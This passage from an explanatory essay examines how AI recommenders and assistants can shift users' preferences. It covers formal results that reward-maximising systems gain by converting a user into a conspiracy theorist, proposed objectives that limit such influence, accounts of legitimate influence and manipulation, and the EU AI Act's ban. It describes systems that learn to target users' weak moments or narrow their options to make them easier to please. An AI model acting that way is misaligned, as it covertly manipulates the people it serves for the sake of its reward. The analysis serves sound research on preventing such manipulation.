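Suppose designers train the system to maximise "real-time reward", meaning Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the start of that step. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement do roughly this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences. It also changes them, so every later one scores +100.

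| Number of steps | Total if the system always shows conspiracy theories | Total if it always does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

Over H steps, influence earns 100(H − 2) and inaction earns 10H, so influence earns more when H is at least 3. Delaying influence doesn't help, since a system that does nothing for one step and then shows conspiracy theories for two earns only 10 − 100 + 100 = 10. With a horizon of three or more, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted.

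Bob's two sets of preferences rank the two outcomes in opposite order. By his original preferences, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300 and three steps of inaction are worth +30. By his changed preferences, the conspiracy theories are worth +300 and inaction is worth −300. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

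A critic could reply that the numbers are unfair to the original Bob. If he hates the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his penalty for the first step should grow with the number of steps he would then spend as one. But the converted Bob could counter this by giving higher scores to staying converted. The original Bob would then need a still larger penalty, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues instead use scores that a person might plausibly report if asked.

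Another of their examples suggests that the problem comes from adding up scores from different versions of a person. The person's original preferences give inaction 5 and influence 0, and the changed preferences give inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by five points. But over four steps, a system that influences the person three times and then stops earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65, compared with 20 for constant inaction. It changes the person only because the changed person gives higher scores to everything. The real-time objective counts a score of 20 from one version as four times a score of 5 from the other, but the two versions' scores may not be on the same scale.

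### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem

Bob's case illustrates a more general result. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues concerns a person whose preferences can change permanently from one set to another, in a finite, deterministic world. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person's preferences.

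This is because the system loses a fixed number of points in bringing about the change but gains points at every later step. If it loses 1,000 points and then gains one extra point per step, it needs a little over 1,000 steps to come out ahead. The theorem does not apply to Bob, because he reverts when the system stops. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, and the system would average 100 points per step after the change, compared with 10 without it. The theorem concerns optimal policies, so a real system might fail to find the higher-scoring strategy in training.

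A short planning horizon seems the obvious remedy, and it prevents some influence but also hides later costs from the system. A system that plans five steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten steps to carry out, and one that plans only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob. However, a misleading headline gets a click today and leaves the reader disillusioned, so later recommendations do worse. A recommender that looks only one step ahead ignores this loss and chooses clickbait every time.

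A recommender that plans further ahead can take the loss into account, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. But a longer horizon could also give a recommender enough time to discover patterns that make people use it compulsively. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and researchers don't yet know whether recommenders in use find such strategies.

Some influence earns more than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step and eventually dropping below zero. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points and inaction 5. Over six, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead through the fifteenth step. Over sixteen, it earns 15 and inaction 16. A designer could therefore create an incentive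 for influence either by shortening the horizon from twenty steps to ten or by lengthening it from five to ten.

It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos by how long it expected the whole viewing session to last. Such a system appears to look one step ahead because it chooses only the next video, but the length of the session depends on everything that happens after that choice. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system will end up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session if its predictions are accurate enough and the company keeps retraining it on the data it generates. In practice, imperfect predictions and changes in users' circumstances may weaken this effect. Similarly, training that scores each of a chat model's replies separately has a horizon of one turn, but it can still reward flattery.

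### Changing what the system is rewarded for

Since no horizon is safe in general, designers can try to limit influence through the objective itself. Four proposals do this, at different costs.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that designers estimate how a recommender system would shift users' preferences before releasing it. Designers would train a user model on records of past interactions to learn how people's preferences respond to what they see, then use it to predict the effects of a new recommender. They would also specify a range of "safe shifts", for example the changes that users would undergo without interference, and optimise the recommender to stay within it. In simulated experiments, the user model effectively estimated preferences and predicted how they would respond to new recommenders. The recommenders that stayed within the safe range avoided manipulative behaviour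 and still generated engagement.

This approach gives up any engagement outside the safe range, and it protects only against shifts that the user model predicts. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024 that the simulations also assumed a known relationship between what users want and what they choose. Nobody knows that relationship for real users, so the inversion problem returns.

Another option is to change whose preferences score each step. Under the "natural shifts" objective, designers use the preferences that the person would have had at that moment if the system had done nothing. Where several are possible, they average the scores according to probability:

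Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

If Bob would have kept his original preferences, every conspiracy theory scores −100, and the system gains nothing by converting him. The objective also accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. If he would have lost interest in football by next year, next year's scores reflect that.

A system that judges outcomes by the preferences people would have had without it gets no credit for helping them develop better ones. It may also still change their preferences, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it unless his assistant motivates him. He would have kept this ambition if left alone, so the assistant scores every step by it, and its best policy is to make him a poet and keep him writing. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, and by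 his new preferences every further step is worth −10. The assistant has changed what he wants and made him miserable in order to satisfy the preferences he would have had without it.

Designers can rule this out by forbidding any departure from the baseline. The system then maximises real-time reward using only policies that leave the probability of every course of θ the same as under inaction. This removes all influence by definition, including influence that people would welcome. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the best remaining policy is inaction. A system could still look up a bus timetable or rearrange a calendar, provided this didn't change what anyone wanted. But help often changes what people want. If Lena asks for an Italian lesson and enjoys Italian more as she improves, the assistant has broken the rule by giving her the lesson.

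Kanwal and Tran would permit some influence but limit the amount. At each time t, they take the average preferences that people would have under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀, and measure the distance d between them:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

A policy is acceptable only if the distances add up to no more than a budget B and no single distance exceeds a cap δ_max. The baseline can be something other than inaction, such as the effect of a human tutor when the system is educational software.

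Suppose that without the assistant Lena would rate her desire to sing in a choir at 3 out of 10 every month. The assistant raises it to 4 in the first month and 5 in the second, where it stays. The monthly distances are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, which total 11 after six months. With a budget of 12 and a cap of 3, this is acceptable. In the seventh month the total reaches 13, which exceeds the budget even if the assistant hasn't mentioned the choir since the second month. A lasting taste therefore uses more of the budget than a passing one, so designers who want to allow lasting benefits need a large budget or a short accounting period.

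Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits only how far they may be from the baseline at any one time. A system could use up the whole allowance in the first month. To limit speed, designers would also need to restrict how much the distance may grow each month. The cap also relies on averages, which can hide large changes. If a feed makes half its users much keener on a political party and the other half much more hostile to it, the average may not move at all. To detect this, designers would have to measure the distance for each person or compare the full range of preferences.

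The budget does not guarantee that the system has no influence, and someone has to choose its size, the cap, the baseline and the measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran present it as a formal sketch and leave these choices open. They also combine it with other requirements, such as not making people's factual errors worse, because a limit on the amount of change does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

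### The baseline is itself a choice

All four proposals depend on a comparison with some other course of events, so critics can object that nobody knows which comparison is right. Doing nothing is easy to define for a thermostat but harder for a video app, which might show a blank screen, the newest videos or random ones. Carroll and colleagues report that researchers studying social media have used reverse-chronological feeds, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all as baselines. In their own clickbait example, they treat ordinary news as inaction, which they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary.

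The measured effect of a platform can depend on what it is compared with. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook reduced people's political polarisation. Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one in 2020 and found no significant change in polarisation. The studies took place around different elections, so other things may explain the contrast. But a platform could also have a large effect compared with its absence and a small one compared with a simpler version of itself.

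Even the direction of influence can depend on the baseline. Suppose Lena's desire for clips is 6 out of 10 after five months with the assistant, but would have been 4 with no app and 7 with a feed of her friends' posts. The assistant has increased her desire for clips compared with having no app, but reduced it compared with the feed. Whichever policy the designers choose as the baseline also has no influence by definition, so a company that chose its current feed would find that the feed had no effect on anyone's preferences.

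Other people's use of AI systems makes the comparison even harder. If all of Lena's friends use similar assistants, their new tastes will affect hers even if she deletes her own assistant. So even her life without the assistant would be influenced by such systems, and a budget for her assistant alone would not account for the assistants' combined effect.

Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but reply that the concept is still useful for analysing what an objective rewards. They also say designers should be more cautious about influence where they can't say what inaction would be. Designers can also measure a change against several baselines. If Lena's desire for clips has risen compared with no app, a chronological feed and random suggestions, the finding holds whichever of these baselines is right.

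### Preferences that may not deserve protection

Even a well-defined baseline can be a bad guide. Without intervention, someone with a gambling addiction would probably keep wanting to gamble. A system that must keep to this course can't help them want to stop, and a budget limits that help as much as it limits harm. The same problem arises if someone wants little because discrimination has left them with few options, which is one kind of adaptive preference. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They point out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and tolerance, and that health services try to change people's desire to smoke.

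Carroll and colleagues give an example that is harder to judge. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge gives her energy, after which she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. The scores are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and think it could reasonably nudge Diana.

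If Carroll and colleagues are right, no general rule that uses only the numbers can give the correct answer in both cases. A ban on influence protects Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist but also leaves Diana on the couch, while a rule that favours the changed preferences produces both changes. A better model could include the facts that distinguish the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very difficult to identify all the relevant facts and learn them from people. It is also not obvious that the trainer should nudge Diana. She may have good reason to want an evening's rest, and a system that overrides her for her own good is paternalistic.

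An exception for bad preferences would also need limits. A company allowed to correct "distorted" preferences has an interest in finding them, and it could classify a user's reluctance to open its app as one. A ban on influence without this exception would not leave that judgement to the company, although the company could still argue about the baseline for measuring influence.

### When only inaction remains

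A less strict rule would allow influence as long as no version of the person objects. Carroll and colleagues call a policy "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, they select one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. Economists call that condition Pareto efficiency, so they named the objective ParetoUD.

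The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor would rather have either career than remain undecided. A system may therefore encourage Taylor towards either one, even though this will change what Taylor wants and a ban on all influence would forbid it.

But in Bob's case, only inaction passes, because the original Bob's objection to the conspiracy theories is enough to rule them out. Inaction always passes, since it is at least as good as itself, and it may be the only option that does when a person's possible preferences conflict sharply. Kanwal and Tran expect this to happen often in real situations.

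Suppose Lena at the start would rate evenings without the assistant at 5. Policies A and D fail because she rates the clips at 2 and the choir at 3, so the rule excludes the policy that is best for her well-being. Policy C passes this first test because she rates language study at 6, but it must also be acceptable to every other Lena the assistant could produce. If the Lena who loves clips would rather have no assistant than one that sets her Italian lessons, she can veto policy C, even if the assistant never shows a clip and that Lena never exists.

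Inaction isn't neutral either. Designers are partly responsible for the result if they choose a rule that prevents a system from helping someone it could have helped. Carroll and colleagues accept that such a rule risks favouring inaction. They add that if the rule allows nothing better than inaction, designers should ask whether to build the system. Not building it may be right for an app whose only purpose is to keep people watching, but that conclusion is less convincing for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use these in order to change.

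### Limits without neutrality

These objections count heavily against the claim that the only legitimate target is no influence at all, but less against limiting influence. A limit can be useful even if the baseline is neither neutral nor good, because it restricts the damage when designers are wrong about which changes are improvements. If an assistant can move Lena's tastes only slightly each month, she or someone else has time to notice a bad change while it is still small. Kanwal and Tran defend their budget similarly. They think preventing AI systems from influencing preferences is an implausible goal, and they want designers to govern the influence instead.

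This defence allows the limit to vary with the situation. Kanwal and Tran argue that systems with small, temporary effects need less scrutiny than those that persist, adapt to each person or have a large influence. The system's purpose can matter too. Someone who signs up for a year of Italian lessons expects to change, so comparing the software with a human tutor makes more sense than comparing it with no lessons. There is no such reason to set a high limit for an assistant that Lena installed to keep track of her evenings.

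A limit slows down good changes as well as bad ones. For a person with an addiction, a slow improvement may be much worse than a fast one, and designers who set a tight budget accept that drawback. The budget also can't determine how a system should use the influence it has. A two-point shift towards clips uses as much of the budget as a two-point shift towards the choir, however the assistant produces it.

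## What makes a change in someone's preferences legitimate?

If designers can't help influencing what people want, they may as well try to influence it for the better. Kanwal and Tran, who want designers to govern influence on preferences because they can't prevent it, come close to this position. The main argument for deliberate steering can be set out in four steps:

1. AI systems that people use regularly will shape some of their preferences, whatever the designers do.
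2. Where shaping is unavoidable, a direction that someone has chosen is better than one that comes about by accident.
3. Some directions benefit the person.
4. Therefore, designers may sometimes steer people's preferences.

Few researchers dispute the first premise, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. An assistant that suggests evening activities has to list them in some order, and whatever comes first gets an advantage. But it doesn't have to remind Lena about choir rehearsals for five months, so anyone defending the reminders has to show that they are good for her or that she agreed to them.

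The third premise is easy to accept in general. Kanwal and Tran trace the deliberate shaping of desires to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train desires through habit. They also cite an experiment in which researchers added automated agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation between particular pairs, and cooperation in the whole network increased. People disagree about what counts as a benefit, but the argument needs only one clear case, such as a gambler who wants to stop and comes to find betting less tempting.

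That leaves the second premise, which is the most doubtful.

### Is a chosen direction better than an accidental one?

Designers who choose a direction can compare the options and rule out the worst, but they will affect people's preferences even if they never think about them. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring preferences with "fairness through unawareness", the mistaken idea that removing race from an algorithm's data stops it from discriminating by race. Other information, such as a postcode, may reveal much the same thing. Similarly, a recommender can change its users' tastes even if nobody at the company has tried to model them.

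Many moral philosophers distinguish between aiming at an effect and foreseeing it as a side effect. A doctor who prescribes a strong painkiller may foresee that it will make the patient drowsy. A doctor who prescribes the same dose to keep a demanding patient quiet does something worse. By the same reasoning, shaping someone's preferences unintentionally could be less wrong than steering them deliberately, even if the resulting preferences are the same.

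The distinction also matters in practice, because people who aim at a result try something else when their first attempt fails. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests using this as a test of intent in machines. If a system adapts its behaviour in ways that maintain or increase its influence on a person, that behaviour looks planned. Suppose Lena ignores a message about the choir. If an ordinary calendar feature sent it, nothing more happens, but an assistant trained to make her want to join will try different messages at different times, and may learn that she gives in on Sunday evenings, when she is lonely.

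Designers can't excuse a harmful side effect they know about by saying they didn't aim at it. A company that learns its clips are making users lose sleep is responsible for what it does next, even if it only wanted clicks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites the philosopher Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without intending to, if they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they do it.

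It can also be hard to tell whether a system is aiming at an effect or just causing it. Ammann (2023), in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, argues that recommenders push people towards simpler and more predictable tastes because companies profit from predictable customers. An AI assistant might improve its performance by narrowing someone's taste in food until they always ask for a burger and fries. A researcher commented in reply that most current recommenders just pick the item the user is most likely to respond to right now. In their view, these systems may make people's tastes more alike, but only by accident, much as television changed what people watched and made. Clickbait, they added, might even make people less predictable. The researcher was more worried about systems that plan ahead.

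Ammann largely agreed, but answered that whether the change is an aim or a side effect depends on where one draws the boundary around the optimising system. A recommender that optimises only one step ahead may belong to a company that keeps whichever version earns the most. Changing people's tastes could then be a side effect of the software and still work like an aim of the business.

The scale of AI systems is another reason to doubt the second premise. A teacher who loves poetry influences a few dozen pupils a year, and their other teachers have other enthusiasms. An assistant with ten million users could push all of them in the same direction. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions people expressed, without any attempt to persuade them. Ammann uses Hardt and colleagues' term "performative power" for a firm's ability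 to change the people who use its system, and so to steer them towards the behaviour it predicted.

If the designers of an AI system that shapes many people's preferences choose its aims badly, they make the same mistake with everyone it influences. However, unintended influence can be just as uniform. Ammann cites studies in which recommenders favoured items that were already popular, which reduced the variety of what people saw. Scale is therefore a reason to be careful about all widespread influence, but it doesn't show that unintended influence is better than deliberate influence.

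One-sided knowledge counts more directly against steering. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) report in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that software can infer people's personalities from their online likes, phone use and taste in music, often more accurately than their close peers can. They warn that AI systems could also measure how suggestible someone is, or how easily the presentation of options sways them. Lena has no comparable knowledge of her assistant, and she can't see what it tells other people. If a singer from the choir keeps inviting her to rehearsals, Lena can avoid the singer or ask mutual friends what she is like. Lena has fewer such defences against the assistant, and needs them most when it is trying to achieve something.

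These objections show that it matters who chooses, though they don't refute the second premise. If Lena decides she would like to enjoy singing and asks the assistant to help, she knows where it is leading her and can stop it. If the company picks the direction using data she can't see, it is much less obvious that a deliberate change is better than an accidental one. Designers could also choose the arrangement that influences her least.

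Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that some steering is permissible. A good aim doesn't justify every way of pursuing it. If the assistant got Lena to join the choir by making every evening at home seem lonely, the benefits of singing would not make that acceptable.

### Judging how the change came about

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it can be difficult to judge a change by whether the new preferences are better than the old ones. When people learn a fact or think something through, their new preferences are better informed. But preferences can also change through drift, an act of will or a transforming experience, and then the new ones are no more informed or rational than the old. The change also affects the standard by which the person would compare them. Avoiding undesirable changes would therefore require an account of which kinds of change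 are legitimate. Several authors have looked for one in the process that produces the change.

On Ammann's account, a change is illegitimate if the person can't determine and correct its course, or if something significantly impedes them from doing so. Lena could come to love singing by going to a few rehearsals out of curiosity, knowing she can stop. She could also come to love it in a choir that isolates members from their friends and exhausts them until they adopt its outlook. She might be equally devoted to singing either way, but only the first change is legitimate.

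Ammann argues that the changes recommenders cause are often illegitimate because users take no meaningful part in them. The order of the options also makes it harder to change course, as does content that is compelling for reasons unrelated to what the user values. But control comes in degrees, and someone who can delete the app has more of it than the exhausted singer. People also sometimes want to give up control. A smoker who wants to change may ask a friend to hide his cigarettes for a month, which makes it harder for him to change his mind. Ammann's account can allow for this if self-imposed limits count as part of determining one's own course.

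Franklin and colleagues start instead from people's preferences about how their preferences change, and look to behavioural science and philosophy for guidance on what people should accept. They cite Colburn, who argues that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this view, inducing an addiction is wrong, but learning and deliberately working on one's own character are fine. They also cite Sunstein, who considers an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Finally, they cite Thaler's warning against "sludge", which includes making something slow or complicated to discourage people from doing what is good for them.

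Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to want methods that aren't manipulative, have their best interests in mind and help them towards their own goals. Because this test refers to people's interests and goals, it judges the outcome as well as the process. A test based only on what people accept would also have a weakness, because it would permit subliminal messages aimed at anyone who didn't mind them.

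*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* reports that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who focus on manipulation online, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, in which people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind, and from coercion, in which the victim knowingly takes the only acceptable option left. Digital technology makes covert influence easier because people stop noticing the tools they use every day.

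Franklin, Tomei and Gorman object that people can sometimes tell that they are being manipulated. Someone being guilt-tripped may know what is happening and give in anyway. If guilt trips are manipulative, then covertness is a warning sign of manipulation but not part of its definition.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues, who wrote *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list four criteria that a definition might use:

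- Incentive: influencing the person improves the system's score in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how the influence serves its objective. This implies nothing about whether the system is conscious.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

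None of the criteria is easy to apply. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, and a language model may manipulate people without an incentive because it has learnt from novels full of manipulative characters. A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent may cover a harmful trick that a system tries once at random, but researchers can't agree on how to measure intent. They also can't identify harm without deciding which changes in preferences are bad.

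Carroll, Chan and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They doubt that all intentional influence is manipulative. For example, software that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. They also note that manipulators needn't lie. If I want to keep you off a plane, I can tell you about real crashes that happened recently.

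### A teacher, a therapist, an advertiser and a coach

These accounts agree about many cases, but not all. Consider four people or systems that try to change what someone wants:

- A teacher sets her class novels that she hopes they will learn to love. The pupils have to attend.
- A therapist helps a patient who has asked to lose his desire to gamble.
- An advertiser uses personal data to work out when a man is tired and unhappy, and shows him holidays at those moments without telling him why.
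- An assistant coaches Lena, who has asked for help in learning to enjoy Italian. It explains its methods and stops when she tells it to.

| | Can the person direct and correct the change? | Would the person accept the method? | Does it covertly exploit a weakness? | Incentive, intent, covertness and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Only partly, since attendance is compulsory | Probably, if she is open and fair | No | Intent, but little covertness or harm |
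| Therapist | Yes, if the patient can leave | Yes, he asked for it | No, unless the therapist exploits his dependence | Intent, perhaps some covertness about technique |
| Advertiser | Hardly, since he doesn't know about it | Probably not | Yes | Incentive, intent and covertness; harm depends on what he buys |
| Coach | Yes | Yes, she asked for it | No | Incentive and intent, but no covertness and no expected harm |

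The teacher is hardest to fit into Ammann's account. Her pupils didn't choose to be there, and young children can't yet direct their own development. One reply is that a good education increases a person's control over later changes in their preferences. A pupil who has learnt to read critically can decide at eighteen that novels aren't worth reading. This reply does less to justify an app that steers adults, because they can already direct their own development and haven't been placed in anyone's care.

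The therapist's case raises the question of what a person has to be aware of. The patient knows the aim and has a rough idea of the method, but he may not recognise each technique as the therapist uses it, and some might not work if he did. Carroll, Chan and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance makes an AI system's influence covert. People may not know how the system makes decisions, how its makers trained it or even that it is running. Requiring Lena to understand the mathematics behind her coach would be too strict, but she should at least know that it is trying to change what she enjoys.

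An advertiser who openly praises a holiday is only trying to persuade, but it is objectionable for him to secretly use what he knows about a man's low moments to sell it to him. Appealing to emotion isn't always manipulative. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, for example, yet it isn't clear that the pictures are manipulative.

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes between having the capacities of an autonomous person and having the right to be treated as one. A misleading campaign can violate that right even if experienced users are too wary to fall for it. The advertiser therefore wrongs the man even if the man sees through the scheme, buys nothing and is not changed by it.

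The coach passes every test as described, but the accounts would differ on some small changes to its design. Suppose it tells Lena it is disappointed whenever she misses a lesson. This may exploit a weakness, but it isn't covert, so Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition doesn't cover it. Lena may still object to the method, and on Ammann's account it matters whether guilt makes it harder for her to stop. Or suppose a language school secretly pays the coach's makers for each customer. Lena's agreement to be coached in Italian didn't include being used as a sales lead.

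The tests in the table all concern one person's dealings with one source of influence. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that this focus is too narrow. They find objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation more convincing when applied to the structure of society than to single interactions, and they think the underlying problem is whether power is legitimate. A teacher answers to parents and a head teacher, and a therapist usually answers to a professional body. The makers of a coaching app with ten million users might treat each user fairly and still have great power over what a population enjoys, without answering to that population for how they use that power.

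### Is consent enough?

Lena's request seems to explain why the coach is acceptable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and meaningfully assent to it are being persuaded, not manipulated. Much then depends on what makes assent meaningful. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman propose that a person makes an informed decision about an AI system when they understand the decision, have accurate information, are free from manipulation and understand how the AI is influencing them. Ticking a box under a long list of terms would rarely meet this standard.

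The person must also be in a fit state to decide. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of informed consent in bioethics that distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. If a gambler in the middle of a binge agrees to receive betting tips, his agreement does little to justify sending them.

Even a calm and well-informed person may be unable to foresee who they will become. Lena can find out how long the lessons last, how the coach works and what share of its users stay with it, but she still won't know what it is like to be someone for whom Italian is one of the best things in life. She may move to Bologna, lose touch with her old friends and be glad she moved. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people in this way transformative. On the usual view of rational choice, people should pick the option whose outcome they value most. That is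 hard to apply to transformative experiences, because Lena's present values may favour staying as she is while the values she would acquire may favour the change.

Agnes Callard, another philosopher, argues that people can still pursue such changes rationally. Someone who doesn't yet enjoy poetry may suspect that it has value she can't appreciate. That suspicion gives her a reason to keep reading, and she understands the reason better as she reads. If Callard is right, people can meaningfully agree to a change without foreseeing the result, as long as they take an active part in it and already have some sense of what they are looking for.

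This supports Lena's consent to language lessons, because she practises and can tell what she is getting out of them. It gives less support to consent to policy A, because a person who lets clips play until she looks forward to them may not be trying to achieve anything. Her consent therefore has to rest on what she can foresee.

Since people learn more as they change, a designer could ask for consent repeatedly. The assistant might stop at the end of each month, describe how Lena's habits have changed, and continue only if she says yes. But by then the assistant has already influenced what she wants. If Lena has come to love clips after three months of watching them, she will probably say yes every time, so even a complete record of her consent may not show that the change was legitimate.

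Setting conditions at the start might help Lena. She could tell the assistant to stop if she sees her friends less than once a week, or to switch itself off for a month before asking her to renew. The first condition depends on how often she sees her friends, so a new taste for clips can't change whether it is met just by changing what she thinks of them. But the conditions also let the earlier Lena constrain the later one, who may find them silly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people whether they approve of a change after it happens, and acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether one can compare a person's different selves in this way.

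Consent isn't always necessary. Young children can't give it, and nobody asks smokers whether they want to see the warnings on cigarette packets. But school curricula and health warnings are public, and citizens can campaign against them or vote out the politicians responsible. They can't oppose an influence they don't know exists.

### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act turns several of these ideas into a legal test. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann (2025) reports in *Prohibited AI practices*, and two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the prohibitions are meant to stop AI systems from reducing people to mere tools for someone else's ends.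 A practice is illegal under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
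4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban, notes that the guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The ban can apply without proof that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to do so, but legislators extended it to systems that have that effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines make an exception if the manipulation is incidental and the company has taken appropriate precautions. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, so it could apply to some cases that resemble a guilt trip.

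Some persuasion remains legal, including emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. The guidelines give the example of a music platform that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match, without recommending too many depressing ones. This may well shape what people like, but it doesn't cause significant harm.

Because the ban requires significant harm, it is much narrower than the ethical accounts. It wouldn't apply to the teacher, the therapist or Lena's coach. It might not apply to the advertiser either, even though he covertly exploits a weakness, because an unwanted holiday isn't usually a serious harm. The case against him would be stronger if he drove people into debts they couldn't repay. Under the guidelines, regulators have to decide case by case, weighing how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are.

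Franklin, Tomei and Gorman criticise the ban for covering behaviour but not preferences. They argue that an AI system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later, and they want the Act to prohibit purposeful and material manipulation of preferences as well. They were writing about the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, but the test in the final Act still concerns distorted behaviour.

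In its guidelines, the Commission partly answers this criticism by interpreting the ban on subliminal techniques to include those that influence how people form values and opinions. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this criterion highly subjective and potentially hard to apply. Even under this interpretation, a regulator would have to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of such harm. The listed conditions set no time limit for the behaviour to follow, but the longer it takes, the harder it is to show that the system caused it.

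Adding preferences to the ban would make violations harder to prove and could make the ban too broad. A regulator can observe purchases and hours of use, but even researchers running large experiments struggle to show that a system has changed what people want. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman also use the broad definition of preferences from Franklin and colleagues (2022). Under that definition, an unqualified ban on changing preferences would cover a song that makes people want to work less for one afternoon. Their proposal avoids this only to the extent that courts can agree on what counts as purposeful and material manipulation.

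A revision of the AI Act signed in July 2026 added prohibitions to Article 5 that take effect on 2 December 2026. Those described in *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) concern realistic images and video made or altered by AI, not influence on what people want.

Policy A would probably be legal under these rules. The clips contain no hidden messages, and Lena can see that the next one starts by itself. The company could argue that she is free to turn autoplay off and that losing an hour's sleep is not a significant harm. A regulator who objected would have to show that the app had impaired her ability to decide, even though by June she would say that watching clips all evening is exactly what she wants.

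## When preferences change, whose verdict counts, the earlier self's or the later self's?

In January, Lena rated a future of evenings spent watching clips 2 out of 10. After five months of policy A, she rates those evenings 9. A company that promises to satisfy its users' preferences could cite the later rating as evidence of success, and its critics could cite the earlier one as evidence of failure. The promise doesn't settle their disagreement because it doesn't specify whether her earlier or later preferences count.

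The question hardly matters for a system that can't change what people want. A route planner can find the road its user prefers now, whether or not he will prefer it next year. But once a system can change preferences, "satisfy the user's preferences" is an incomplete target, because it doesn't specify whether the preferences before or after the change count.

### Making people easier to please

An assistant can close the gap between what someone wants and what they get by changing either one. Suppose a man wants to hear live music every week, his assistant can find him a concert one week in four, and its makers score it by how often he gets what he wants. The assistant scores 25% by finding concerts, but it scores 100% if it persuades him to be content with recordings, which are always available, even though he then hears no live music.

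Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case based on the cooking video game Overcooked. A person and a robot make soup together, and each soup takes three onions and one plate. The person gets points for finished soups and a small bonus for each item they deliver of the kind they prefer, onions or plates. They also come to like whichever job they do. Someone who prefers onions can earn three bonus points per soup, while someone who prefers plates can earn only one. If the robot's objective is to maximise the person's score by their preferences at each moment, its best strategy is to keep a person who prefers plates away from them until they give up and carry onions. The person then has an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to restricted options, because the robot restricted their options. This is a thought experiment, and nobody trained a robot to test it.

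Wanting less isn't always a loss. The Stoics recommended it, and a man who learns to enjoy recordings may be glad to stop trying to get tickets. But the assistant scores the same 100% whether he is content with recordings or has just given up on getting tickets.

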